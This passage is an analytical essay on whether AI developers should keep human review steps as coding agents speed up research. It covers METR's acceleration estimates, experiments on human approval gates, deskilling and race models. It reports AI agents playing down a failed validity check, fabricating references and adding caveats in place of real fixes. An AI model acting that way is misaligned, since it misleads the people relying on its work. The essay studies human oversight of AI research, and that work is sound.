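Delays unrelated to review can also limit the gains from faster coding. Suppose AI makes coding three times faster at a software company, but its releases rise by only 25%. If nothing else about the work has changed, Amdahl's law implies that coding originally took 30% of the time.

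The other 70% would include human review, but also design, testing, talking to customers and deciding what to release. Some of the extra code might not be worth releasing. The small rise in releases would therefore not measure how much review slows the company down, and the company would be wrong to expect that removing reviewers would fix it. AI research also differs from ordinary software development because an unpolished program can still produce a useful experimental result.

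Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code implies about research. If the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones, every standard economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Kwa also notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second human did.

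A commenter on Kwa's note explains why the eightfold figure is surprising. If researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each useful line of code still needs as much of that other work, they could produce at most twice as much useful code, however fast the agents were. Anthropic reported eight times as much code. Perhaps coding took up more of the original time, or many of the new lines have little value, or people now do much less thinking per line. If the last explanation is right, some of the speed has already come from applying less human judgment to each change.

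### How much acceleration is at stake

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an outside estimate of how much faster research has become. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

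In a conclusion quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR thinks Anthropic is likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate. Some news reports shortened this to the broader claim that Anthropic is developing its AI twice as fast as a year ago.

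The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the improvement in real work.

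Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. That is a sensible reason, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment more than METR would like.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration but stresses that this number is very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace has risen to 1.9 times the old rate and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times the old rate.

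This helps to explain an apparent conflict with Anthropic's own assessment. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document released with the model in September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling due to AI. According to thezvi, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. METR's figure of about two includes every cause of acceleration and draws on newer, unreleased models, so both findings could be right. But the top of METR's confidence interval, 2.8, would put AI's contribution at about 2.4, well above the threshold.

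Anthropic has been close to that line for some time. Its public risk report in August said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, but Zinner notes that it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

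Tadepalli thinks METR gives AI too much credit for the acceleration. A company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips to test their ideas on, and counting that extra compute brings AI's share below half. On METR's central figure, AI alone would then have raised the pace to less than 1.45 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument is about the compute researchers use for experiments.

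For judging how much human steps slow research, whether Anthropic's speedup is 1.5 or 2 matters less than how Anthropic achieved it. Its staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions play a smaller part. Anthropic therefore seems to have gained most of its speedup with people still involved. A developer can keep its human steps without losing the speed it has already gained, but it gives up any further speed that removing them could bring. METR's figures don't measure that further speed.

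Staff estimates suggest that this further speed could be large. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that were true, and the company as a whole were moving only twice as fast, something would be slowing it by a factor of six. Human judgment and the supply of chips would be obvious possible causes.

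But METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort in informal Slack polls and an individual's gain isn't the same as a company's. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly disputes an earlier claim of a fourfold gain, calling it very unlikely if taken literally. It would mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as having every technical employee work four hours for every one they work now, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding. A manager who trusted the twelvefold figure would greatly overestimate how much speed removing people would gain.

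### From a slowdown to a lost lead

If human steps make a developer 10% slower than an otherwise identical rival, in twelve months it does the work its rival did in 10.8. It finishes the year about 1.2 months behind, or a little over five weeks. Amodei called a delay of six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

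The delays are much larger for the 100-hour project. After a year, a team that judges every project would be 8.6 months behind a rival that judges none, and a team that judges one in ten would be 2.4 months behind. If training takes a fixed 40 hours, judging every project would leave the team 3.75 months behind. These are illustrations, but they show that a developer could plausibly lose a few days or most of a year, depending on how it arranges the same kind of review.

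In a simple model, the lag doesn't compound even when AI models help build their successors. If the careful developer always moves at 90% of the speed its rival had at the same level of capability, it takes 11% longer to reach each level. After a year it is 1.2 months behind. The gap in capability does grow as research speeds up, because the rival makes more progress in those 1.2 months. If the pace has doubled, the rival makes as much progress in that time as it used to make in 2.4 months.

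The assumption most likely to fail is that the slowdown stays at 10%. If everything except the human steps became twice as fast, those steps would take up 18% of the time, and the developer would lose 2.2 months a year. To stay at 10%, people would have to roughly double their own speed or review about half as much. A developer will therefore have to reconsider how much checking to accept each time a faster generation of agents arrives.

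Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Prospectuses list almost anything that might go wrong, so we can't infer from the warning how large a slowdown Anthropic expects.

### What a developer would have to measure

A developer could start by recording when each judgment step was requested, when a person began it and when they finished. This would separate the time spent waiting for a reviewer from the time spent reviewing. If a review comes back after two hours but took someone only ten minutes, the developer should find more reviewers or organise them better before it considers removing the step.

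Measuring how much human review slows research also requires a record of what work stopped during each review, not only how long the review took. A two-day review doesn't slow research if the chips stay busy and no other experiment depends on the answer, but it could slow research a lot if a thousand chips sit idle.

The harder problem is choosing what to count as progress. In a May survey, METR (2026) separated gains in speed from gains in value, because people use AI to do quick extra tasks that they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing. A team without approval gates would probably run more low-value experiments. If the developer counted experiments or lines of code, it would conclude that the gates had prevented a lot of research, even though some of the experiments they stopped were hardly worth running. It would do better to count findings that a second team could reproduce and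 that changed the training recipe.

A fair comparison is also difficult. If managers choose which experiments skip approval, they will tend to pick the simple ones, which would have finished sooner anyway. METR (2026) had a related problem when measuring how much AI speeds up software developers. It reported in February that tasks on which developers expected AI to help most were often missing from the data, so its estimate was probably too low. An AI developer that let its busiest teams opt out of a study of human review would likely miss the teams that lose the most time to review.

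A developer could measure the effect of waiting for human approval by assigning 200 comparable experiments at random to two groups. Half would wait for a person's approval, and the other half would start at once, with a person reviewing them as they ran. After six months, the developer would count each group's reproducible findings, chip time and researchers' hours, including time spent repeating work because of mistakes. This would show whether waiting for approval had reduced the team's research output by 10% or 1%, or had saved more time than it took. Six months would be too short to show whether researchers were losing skills, and the experiment might miss an error that only causes trouble in the next model.

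## What the human steps preserve

A developer that gives up some speed to keep human judgment could get three benefits. Reviewers might catch errors before anyone builds on them. People might choose better experiments than agents would. And people who keep doing this work might still be able to judge what agents produce next year. In the mathematics example, people would notice the duplicated texts and decide whether to test the new ordering in a larger run, and some of the team could still read the program if they stopped trusting the agents. The evidence for each benefit is quite different, and very little of it comes from inside an AI developer.

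### Catching errors

The most direct test comes from economics. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had AI agents run 200 studies on four health and population datasets. Half of the studies went from question to finished paper without human approval. In the other half, a person had to approve the research question, then the method for telling cause from correlation, and then the decision to publish. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the reasoning in both halves. Three experts checked whether the data could answer the question, whether the method supported a causal claim, and whether the text matched the results. They found critical failures in 72% of the studies done without human approval and 16% of those done with it.

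The gates may not account for the whole difference, because the gated system also restricted what the AI could do. Fixed programs prepared the data and calculated the statistics, whereas in the ungated system the model wrote its own code for both. To separate the effects of the two changes, Zhu and colleagues ran another 80 studies on two of the datasets, 20 for each combination. The table gives the share that failed.

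| | With human gates | Without human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% (4 of 20) | 35% (7 of 20) |
| AI-written code | 45% (9 of 20) | 70% (14 of 20) |

Adding both changes cut failures by 50 percentage points. The gates account for 15 to 25 of those points, depending on which change you make first. Using fixed code instead of letting the model write its own statistics code accounts for the other 25 to 35. So the gates probably helped, but the fixed code helped at least as much.

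Even this smaller effect is uncertain. It would take about 135 runs per combination to reliably tell a failure rate of 20% from one of 35%, and Zhu and colleagues had 20. Across code types, 13 of 40 gated runs failed and 21 of 40 ungated ones did, a gap that chance would produce roughly one time in ten. The gated system in the main experiment also included AI approval agents that the ungated one lacked, so people may not be responsible for all of the gates' effect.

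The scoring also favours the gates. When a person refused to publish a flawed study, Zhu and colleagues counted the run as a success because the flaw went no further. That suits the aim of keeping false claims out of journals, but a person who rejected everything would have a failure rate of zero. Of the 100 gated runs in the main experiment, 35 had methods that couldn't support a causal claim, yet only 16 counted as failures. At most 65 gated runs therefore produced a sound study, compared with 28 ungated ones. That is still more than twice as many, a large improvement for the gates and fixed code together.

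One of the stopped studies shows how a human gate can help even when the software has already found the problem. The agents studied whether a Chinese health insurance scheme for rural residents affected inflammation, using city residents as the comparison group. This method works only if the two groups were following similar trends before the scheme began, and the fixed code found that they weren't. The early AI drafts reported the failed check but played it down, and suggested that a narrower sample might fix the problem. Later rounds of AI review gave the problem more weight, and the person at the final gate refused to publish the study.

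Catching other failures didn't obviously require a person. Invented references and other fabrications were the main problem in 21 ungated runs but only three gated ones. A program that looks up every reference could catch many of these. A developer that wants to save its reviewers' time should automate such checks before asking them to read faster.

A large trial from Yale seems to point the other way. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers short professional tasks, such as interpreting a statistical test or writing a report. Some worked alone, and the others could use one of thirteen AI models. Experts graded the results out of 7. On the analytical tasks, people averaged 3.52 alone and 4.34 with AI. The models also did these tasks alone, and the best scored above 6.

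Participants' average grade stayed around 4.35 whichever model they had. They improved the weaker models' work but made the stronger models' work worse. Participants earned double pay for a grade of 5 or more, so many of those with the best models could apparently have made more money by submitting the model's own answer.

The participants in Merali's study did the tasks themselves with a chatbot's help, choosing what to ask it and what to keep. Some may never have seen the answer that the model would have given to the whole task. They weren't reviewing finished work, so the result doesn't show that human review cancels out the gains from better AI. A reviewer who can only approve finished work, reject it or send it back may reject good work, but can't make it worse by rewriting it. Merali's result is a good reason to keep reviewers from rewriting an agent's work once the agent is clearly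 better at the task, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they should be able to stop it.

Rejecting good work becomes a bigger problem as agents improve. Suppose a reviewer catches half of all flawed programs but also stops 5% of sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 programs are flawed, she stops 50 flawed programs and 45 sound ones. If better agents reduce the number of flawed programs to 10, she stops five flawed programs and about 50 sound ones. She is as accurate as before, but she now stops about ten sound programs for every flawed one. Her review would then be worthwhile only if the remaining flaws were very harmful.

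It also matters which errors the human reviewer catches. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10 of every 100 flaws. If the human reviewer catches half of those ten, five get through. If she catches only flaws the AI reviewer also catches, all ten get through. A developer that wants to know whether it still needs human reviewers should therefore test them on work its AI reviewers have already passed.

### Choosing what to do next

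The two results of Anthropic's comparison of next steps, 64% where the researcher had gone astray and about 20% where the researcher's move was strong, can be combined to ask when a developer should simply let the model decide. If f is the share of decisions at which researchers go astray, the model has the better idea more than half the time when

0.64f + 0.20(1 − f) > 0.5

which requires f to be above about 0.68. Researchers would have to be going astray at more than two thirds of their decisions before always following the model became the better policy. This assumes that the two sets of moments are typical and that good and bad choices matter equally, so it is only a rough guide. But it shows why the 64% figure alone is a poor argument for removing people.

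A researcher who can tell whether her own suggestion or the model's is better would do best, because she could follow the model when she was mistaken and ignore it otherwise. This is hard, since people who are mistaken usually don't know it.

Nobody carried out the models' suggestions in this comparison, so the judge could see how the researcher's choice had turned out but had to imagine how the model's choice would have turned out. This probably helped the models somewhat, because the judge never saw their suggestions fail. Even so, the models improved quickly at the difficult moments, so this human advantage may not last long.

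These were small decisions in sessions that a person was already running. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could make the larger ones. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model expects. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use and chips for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' work as if they were reviewing it for the conference, and gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

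The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. Their initial ideas resembled those of the original authors. They went wrong when they had to decide what their results meant. Both agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them when the tests failed, and settled for something weaker. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but chose a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

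AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws that the original authors later raised. One AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision. But the AI reviews listed serious problems alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. Much the same happened in the insurance study, and in both cases the AI systems could describe the problem long before they treated it as a reason to stop.

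This makes the replacement view less convincing for open-ended research, though Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge limits to their results. Both papers deserved rejection, so the researchers can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised bad research or would have rejected anything. The human graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers is also a tiny sample, though a repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in similar ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers, including with Anthropic's newer Opus 5.

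Nobody tried the most important arrangement, in which a researcher looks at the agent's work after five hours and tells it to keep exploring, so we don't know how much a brief human review would have helped. The graders had also spent months on the same questions before they judged the agents' answers, and a manager with only ten minutes might have approved both papers.

How much any of this matters to a frontier developer depends on how much of its research is open-ended, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It regularly asks its models to make a small training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Having a person approve each change would add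 little, because a timer and correctness checks already show whether the change worked.

Someone still has to decide that speed is the right thing to measure. In the mathematics example, an agent could find the ordering that gives the highest score without anyone asking whether the test measures reasoning or just familiarity with textbook problems. Human direction seems most valuable for choices about what to measure. There are far fewer of these than changes to the code, so a developer could keep people in charge of them without having people read every change.

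### Keeping people able to judge

People need to know the work to make these choices well, and it is harder to know work that someone else does. One Anthropic employee said they had last written code about five months earlier. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned some of 52 software developers to use AI while learning a software library, then tested everyone without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a paper on AI and practice, reports that the AI users scored 17% lower, a gap unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.010). They also hadn't finished significantly faster. Those who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest, but they chose how to use it, so they may have been weaker or less interested to begin with.

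This experiment tested learning rather than the loss of existing skills. Even experienced researchers, who might forget little after a year of working with agents, have to keep learning because training methods change quickly. New recruits have to learn nearly everything. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, points out that a junior developer who learns badly in 2025 wouldn't normally be doing senior design work until 2030 to 2035. It also cites a 2024 finding by Joyner and colleagues that people may not notice their own skills decaying, so a company can't rely on its researchers to tell it whether they still understand the work.

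The best-known evidence for deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for growths and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, discusses a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

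That is a drop of about a fifth, which would be alarming if AI caused it. But the doctors and patients were not randomly assigned, and the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the analysis missed. The true drop could also plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

A more recent trial in Norway found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. The inexperienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it, but the last figure wasn't significantly different from the first after adjusting for differences between patients.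 Six of the 13 doctors did worse after using AI than before, five did better and two stayed about the same.

Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided performance, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that people may become less vigilant while they are used to AI and recover once it is gone. Their study was too small to rule out a modest lasting loss, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies each in the final phase.

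AI researchers are in a similar position to the Polish doctors, because they use agents every day and also have to judge them. If their skills would recover after a few months without agents, that would be reassuring in the long run but little help to someone who has to decide by tomorrow whether an agent has corrupted a training run.

There are good reasons to doubt that the colonoscopy results transfer to AI research, where the loss of skill could be larger or smaller. The doctors still carried out every examination themselves, while a researcher can hand over a whole task, so the researcher may lose more. But spotting a growth on a screen mostly takes attention, which people might lose more easily than the ability to follow an argument or read a program. The skills that matter in AI research also change. For example, forgetting how to format a chart doesn't make a researcher worse at judging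 an experiment.

None of these studies tested whether human steps prevent deskilling. Reading an agent's program probably preserves less skill than writing one, and approving a summary preserves almost none. Independent reproduction and unaided practice should preserve more because people do the work themselves. That is a plausible guess, but evidence of deskilling doesn't show that an afternoon of practice every two weeks would stop it.

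### What changes as models improve

Of the three benefits, the benefit of catching routine errors will probably shrink the fastest. Agents will make fewer of them, AI reviewers will find more of the rest, and human reviewers will delay more sound work for each flaw they catch. People should remain useful for longer where no test can distinguish good work from bad, especially in deciding whether an experiment answers the intended question.

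Zhu and colleagues have some evidence that people add more where the work is unfamiliar to the model. Their largest improvement came on population registers from Qing-dynasty China, where 88% of ungated runs failed but only 16% of gated ones did. On a modern survey of retirement and health, the rates were 64% and 20%. A search of medical literature for the datasets' names found two results for the registers and over 5,000 for the survey. There were just 25 runs of each kind per dataset, and the improvement again came from the gates and fixed code together. But if the pattern is real, human checks would stay useful longest on new kinds of research, which AI developers do a lot of.

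They also offer a mathematical model of how to divide a person's attention between a gate on one task and general oversight of the whole project. The best share to spend on the gate is

λ* = (1/ψ<sub>A</sub>) × ln(χnψ<sub>A</sub>/ψ<sub>Z</sub>)

Here n is the number of candidate outputs the agent produces for the task, and χ is larger when those outputs are closer in quality. ψ<sub>A</sub> and ψ<sub>Z</sub> measure how much a given amount of attention achieves at the gate and in general oversight, respectively. If χnψ<sub>A</sub> is no larger than ψ<sub>Z</sub>, the best share is zero and the task needs no gate of its own. The gate should get more attention as agents produce more candidates.

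The formula doesn't include how familiar the model is with the task. Work on a familiar task is better with or without a gate, so the gate prevents fewer failures, but the best way to divide attention stays the same. But this follows from what Zhu and colleagues assume, including that attention at the gate reduces a coordination burden that general oversight can't. They didn't measure whether that is true. The formula isn't a good reason to keep a gate, but it is a useful reminder that the number of outputs matters as well as their quality.

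The human advantage in choosing directions also seems to be shrinking, although we only have good evidence of this for small decisions. Kirgis and colleagues' agents did badly when they had to judge a whole project. It would be unwise to assume that people will keep this advantage for years, or to remove them now because they might lose it later.

The need to maintain people's skills is different because it grows as agents take over more of the work. A researcher who writes half of her own code gets plenty of practice from her job, but once she writes none, she gets only the practice her employer arranges. Whether her skills are still worth paying for depends on how likely the developer is to need someone who can judge the work without trusting an AI system. Better models may make such occasions rarer, but could also make them more serious, because agents would by then be doing much more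 of the research.

### An experiment inside a developer

A developer could measure how much time human approval takes by randomly assigning experiments to wait for it or proceed without it. To find out what people add to AI review, the developer would need four groups of experiments: one with no review, one with AI review, one with human review and one with both. It could plant known flaws in the work, as Pistillo and colleagues propose, and remove any that got through before they affected a real model. The most useful comparison would be between AI review alone and both together. If adding people reduced the share of flaws that got through from 20% to 10%, the developer would need about 200 flawed experiments in each group to detect the difference reliably. Agents could easily run that many, but people would need a lot of time to review them.

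The planted flaws should include programs that run without errors but answer the wrong question. If all the flaws were ordinary bugs, AI reviewers would probably do very well, and the developer would learn little about the errors that people are supposed to be better at catching.

To test direction, the developer could pick decisions at random and try both the researcher's choice and the model's with the same amount of compute. People who didn't know who had made each choice would then judge which result was more useful. This would improve on Anthropic's comparison by including ordinary decisions and by trying the models' ideas, so that they could fail. For larger decisions, the developer could use its own unpublished research to repeat the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues. One agent would work alone, and another would get half an hour of a researcher's time each day. If the second agent's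 papers were much better, a brief human gate would clearly be worth having.

Skill would take longer to test. The developer could randomly assign some researchers to spend an afternoon every two weeks working without AI, while the others work as usual. At the start, after six months and after a year, everyone would look for faults in unfamiliar training runs without help. They should also review some flawed work with a persuasive explanation from an agent, because that is closer to what a reviewer faces.

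About 30 researchers in each group would be enough to detect an effect as large as the one in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. Detecting an effect less than half that size would take about 175 in each group, so several developers might have to pool their results. Researchers in the practice group would give up about 5% of their working time for a year before anyone knew whether the practice had helped.

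## When keeping the steps pays in a race

A developer could run all of these experiments and still not know whether to keep its human steps, because the answer also depends on what its rivals do.

### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers each decide whether to keep their human steps or drop them. Keeping them brings a private benefit, b, such as the month a team saves by finding the duplicated mathematics texts before a large run. It also takes time, and c is the value of the research the developer could have done in that time. A developer that drops the steps while its rival keeps them gains g from being ahead, perhaps in customers and recruits, and the rival loses l from being behind. Each developer that drops the steps also does harm h to both. For example, an accident at one company might turn the public against the whole industry.

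The table shows what a developer gets from each choice.

| | Rival keeps the steps | Rival drops the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps the steps | b − c | b − c − l − h |
| Developer drops the steps | g − h | −2h |

If the rival keeps the steps, the developer does better by keeping them too when b − c is greater than g − h, which rearranges to

b + h > c + g

If the rival drops them, the developer does better by keeping them when b − c − l − h is greater than −2h, which rearranges to

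b + h > c + l

When a developer decides whether to keep human judgment in its research, it counts only the harm that its own choice would do to itself. It suffers the harm its rival causes whichever it chooses, and the rival bears the harm that the developer does to it.

Here are the payoffs for three sets of invented numbers, all with c = 3 and h = 3. Only the comparisons matter, so a negative payoff doesn't mean the company is losing money.

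| | Rival keeps: keep | Rival keeps: drop | Rival drops: keep | Rival drops: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 2, g = 4, l = 4 | −1 | 1 | −8 | −6 |
| b = 2, g = 1, l = 4 | −1 | −2 | −8 | −6 |
| b = 5, g = 4, l = 4 | 2 | 1 | −5 | −6 |

With b = 2 and g = l = 4, a developer gets 2 points more by dropping the steps, whatever its rival does. Both therefore drop them and get −6 each, when they would have got −1 each by both keeping them. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because a developer that is certain its rival will keep the steps still gains by dropping them.

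If g falls to 1, a developer prefers to keep the steps as long as its rival does. This might happen if a developer already has as many customers as its chips can serve, but has borrowed heavily and can't afford to lose them. Being ahead is then worth little, while being behind is still very costly. This is an assurance game, in which each developer keeps the steps if it trusts the other enough. If p is the probability that the rival keeps them, the developer should keep its own when

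b + h > c + pg + (1 − p)l

With these numbers, a developer does better by keeping the steps only if p, the probability that its rival keeps them, is above two thirds. A developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to keep or drop the steps will therefore drop its own, even though it would prefer that both keep them.

When b = 5 and g = l = 4, a developer does better by keeping the steps, whatever its rival does. If the rival is careless, the developer gets −5 instead of 2, but it would get −6 if it dropped its own steps too. The self-interest view assumes that developers are usually in this position.

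Real developers won't all have the same payoffs. Suppose the leader is in the assurance game, while a follower has much more to gain from a lead and is in the prisoner's dilemma. The follower will drop its steps whatever the leader does. The leader can predict this, and its best response is to drop its own steps too. So a single competitor that would gain a lot from speed can be enough to end human judgment at both companies.

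### When the speed cost rises

Human steps slow research relatively more as agents speed up the work around them. Changing only c in the assurance game (b = 2, h = 3, g = 1 and l = 4) shows the effect.

| Speed cost | What each developer does |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Keeps the steps whatever its rival does |
| 1 to 4 | Keeps them if it trusts its rival enough |
| 4 to 8 | Drops them, though both would prefer that both kept them |
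| Above 8 | Drops them, and both prefer it that way |

Cooperation becomes fragile well before c reaches 4. At c = 2, a developer has reason to keep the steps only if it thinks there is at least a one in three chance that its rival will too. That minimum rises to two in three at c = 3 and five in six at c = 3.5. Cooperation can therefore fail as c rises, even if no developer becomes greedier or less honest.

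If skipping the steps saves more time, it also produces a bigger lead, so g and l will probably rise along with c. In the example where keeping the steps always pays, raising all three by about 15% is enough to create a prisoner's dilemma. Better AI reviewers would also make a prisoner's dilemma more likely by reducing b.

When c is above 8, both developers are better off without the steps, but everyone else may not be, because h includes only the harm to the two companies. In Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, and gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for addressing them. On average, the experts put the chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe within five years at 16.6% if organisations carried on as usual. A catastrophe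 could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These estimates are subjective and cover very different outcomes, but the harm to the public could be much larger than the harm to the developers.

### What makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an influential early model of an AI race, in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. If it does, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

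Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety slightly has a better chance of winning, but also a greater chance of causing a disaster if it wins. With n teams, these effects balance when each team's safety level is

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when μ = 2 and e = 1, meaning that a team minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

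| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make a race more dangerous, because each is less likely to win and so gives less weight to the danger of winning recklessly. But if capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams make the race safer, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that saw no need for shortcuts. Halving the enmity between teams cuts the risk from 60% to 20% for the five teams that know nothing about capability.

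In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing rivals' capability can increase the danger. A leader that knows its lead is small cuts its safety to protect it. This is not a reason for developers to hide how they review their research, because teams in the model learn about each other's capability, not about how careful each one is. Each team also chooses its level of safety only once, so it can't reward a careful rival by being careful in return.

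*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, gives five conditions for cooperation between companies that closely fit the two-developer game. A company is more likely to cooperate if it trusts its rivals (a higher p), gains more from mutual cooperation (a higher b or lower c), loses less when a rival doesn't reciprocate (a lower l), gains less by exploiting a careful rival (a lower g) and would suffer more if nobody cooperated (a higher h).

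They also question how much being first is worth. A company that enters a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and sometimes this outweighs the leader's advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the claim that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, partly because the rewards of racing may be smaller than they look and partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. If developers overestimate g, they could drop steps they would have done better to keep. But correcting one developer's estimate wouldn't help much if its closest rival still overestimated g.

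### Who suffers from a careless developer

In some models, the risk from skipping safety steps falls mainly on the developer that skips them. In *To regulate or not* (2019), participants who ignore safety procedures develop faster and avoid the expense of the procedures, but bear the risk themselves. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a repeated game between two companies. In each round, the unsafe choice earns 1.4 points more than the safe one, whatever the rival does, but adds to the company's own risk. The race lasts nine rounds on average, so a company that is always unsafe earns about 12.6 extra points before counting that risk and the prize for winning. If real accidents also harm mainly the developer that causes them, developers have a strong selfish reason to be careful.

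*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result. In its model, a catastrophe hits every competitor, so the harm cancels out of each developer's decision about whether to race, even if that developer fears the catastrophe a great deal.

In the two-developer game so far, each careless developer has added its own harm. Suppose instead that the full harm h happens once if either developer drops the steps. A developer with a careless rival can no longer prevent any harm by being careful, so it should keep the steps only if b > c + l. With b = 5, c = 3 and l = 4, it now drops them if its rival does, but still keeps them if its rival does. The example in which keeping the steps was always better has become an assurance game. A developer that defends its speed by arguing that someone else will build dangerous AI anyway is assuming that its own carelessness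 adds no harm. That assumption is much less plausible for a corrupted training recipe, which mostly affects the developer's own models, than for a single worldwide catastrophe.

### Why competitors go faster than they would together

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons for racing. Each developer wants the prize for being ahead, and each counts only part of the danger it creates. In the prisoner's dilemma above, removing either reason would make both developers keep the steps. Without a prize for speed, b + h is 5 and c is only 3. If each developer counted the harm to its rival as well as to itself, the benefits of keeping the steps would total 8 and the losses 7.

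Gan models three developers, each choosing how much of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they chose one pace together, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%. Removing only the prize for speed would reduce the chance from 75% to 12%, while making each developer count all the danger its own research adds would reduce it to 33%.

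Gan expresses this as the amount of danger that one more month of delay must remove before a developer will accept the month. For N competing developers, that is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

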